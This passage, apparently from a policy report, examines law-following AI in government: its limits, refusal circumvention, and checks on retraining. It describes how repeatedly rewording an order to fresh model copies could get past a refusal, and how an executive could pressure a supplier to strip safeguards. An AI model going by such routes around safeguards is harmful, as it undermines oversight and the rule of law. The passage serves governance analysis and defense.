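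The participants were less sure how strictly such systems should obey the law. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Judges disagree about whether to follow the words of a statute or its purpose, and developers would have to choose. A president's lawyers could exploit this disagreement. If the system treats official legal opinions as authoritative, the government can obtain an opinion that an order is lawful, as governments have often done to reassure human officials.

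A million copies of one AI model are less independent than a million human officials, because whatever persuades one copy will probably persuade the rest. An official who refuses an order remembers it, but a government can keep rewording the order and giving it to fresh copies that don't remember the earlier attempts. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of getting past the model's refusal, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make such attempts harder and reduce the danger of secret loyalties.

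A determined executive could retrain the model or put pressure on its supplier, and would probably do so rather than argue with the model. A supplier that gives in can change every copy at once. Lawfare's list of recent threats to the rule of law includes government attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards against misuse. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon issued an ultimatum to Anthropic, whose chief executive had repeatedly objected to unchecked government use of AI.

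Law-following AI would also not prevent lawful concentrations of power. Rozenshtein thinks current constitutional doctrine permits most of what he describes, so a law-following system could enforce every minor rule against everyone or apply the president's preferences to every decision. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly argues that acts which are harmless when people do them may do damage when AI systems do them at enormous speed and scale. Legislators wrote most existing laws for people, who can do far less in a day.

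Human signature requirements and law-following AI may therefore work best together. Congress could require the consent of officers appointed by different bodies before anyone retrains a government model or switches off its refusals, and require that a court receive a record of every change. Independent officers would then control the decision that affects all the others, but a would-be autocrat would need to replace only a handful of people.
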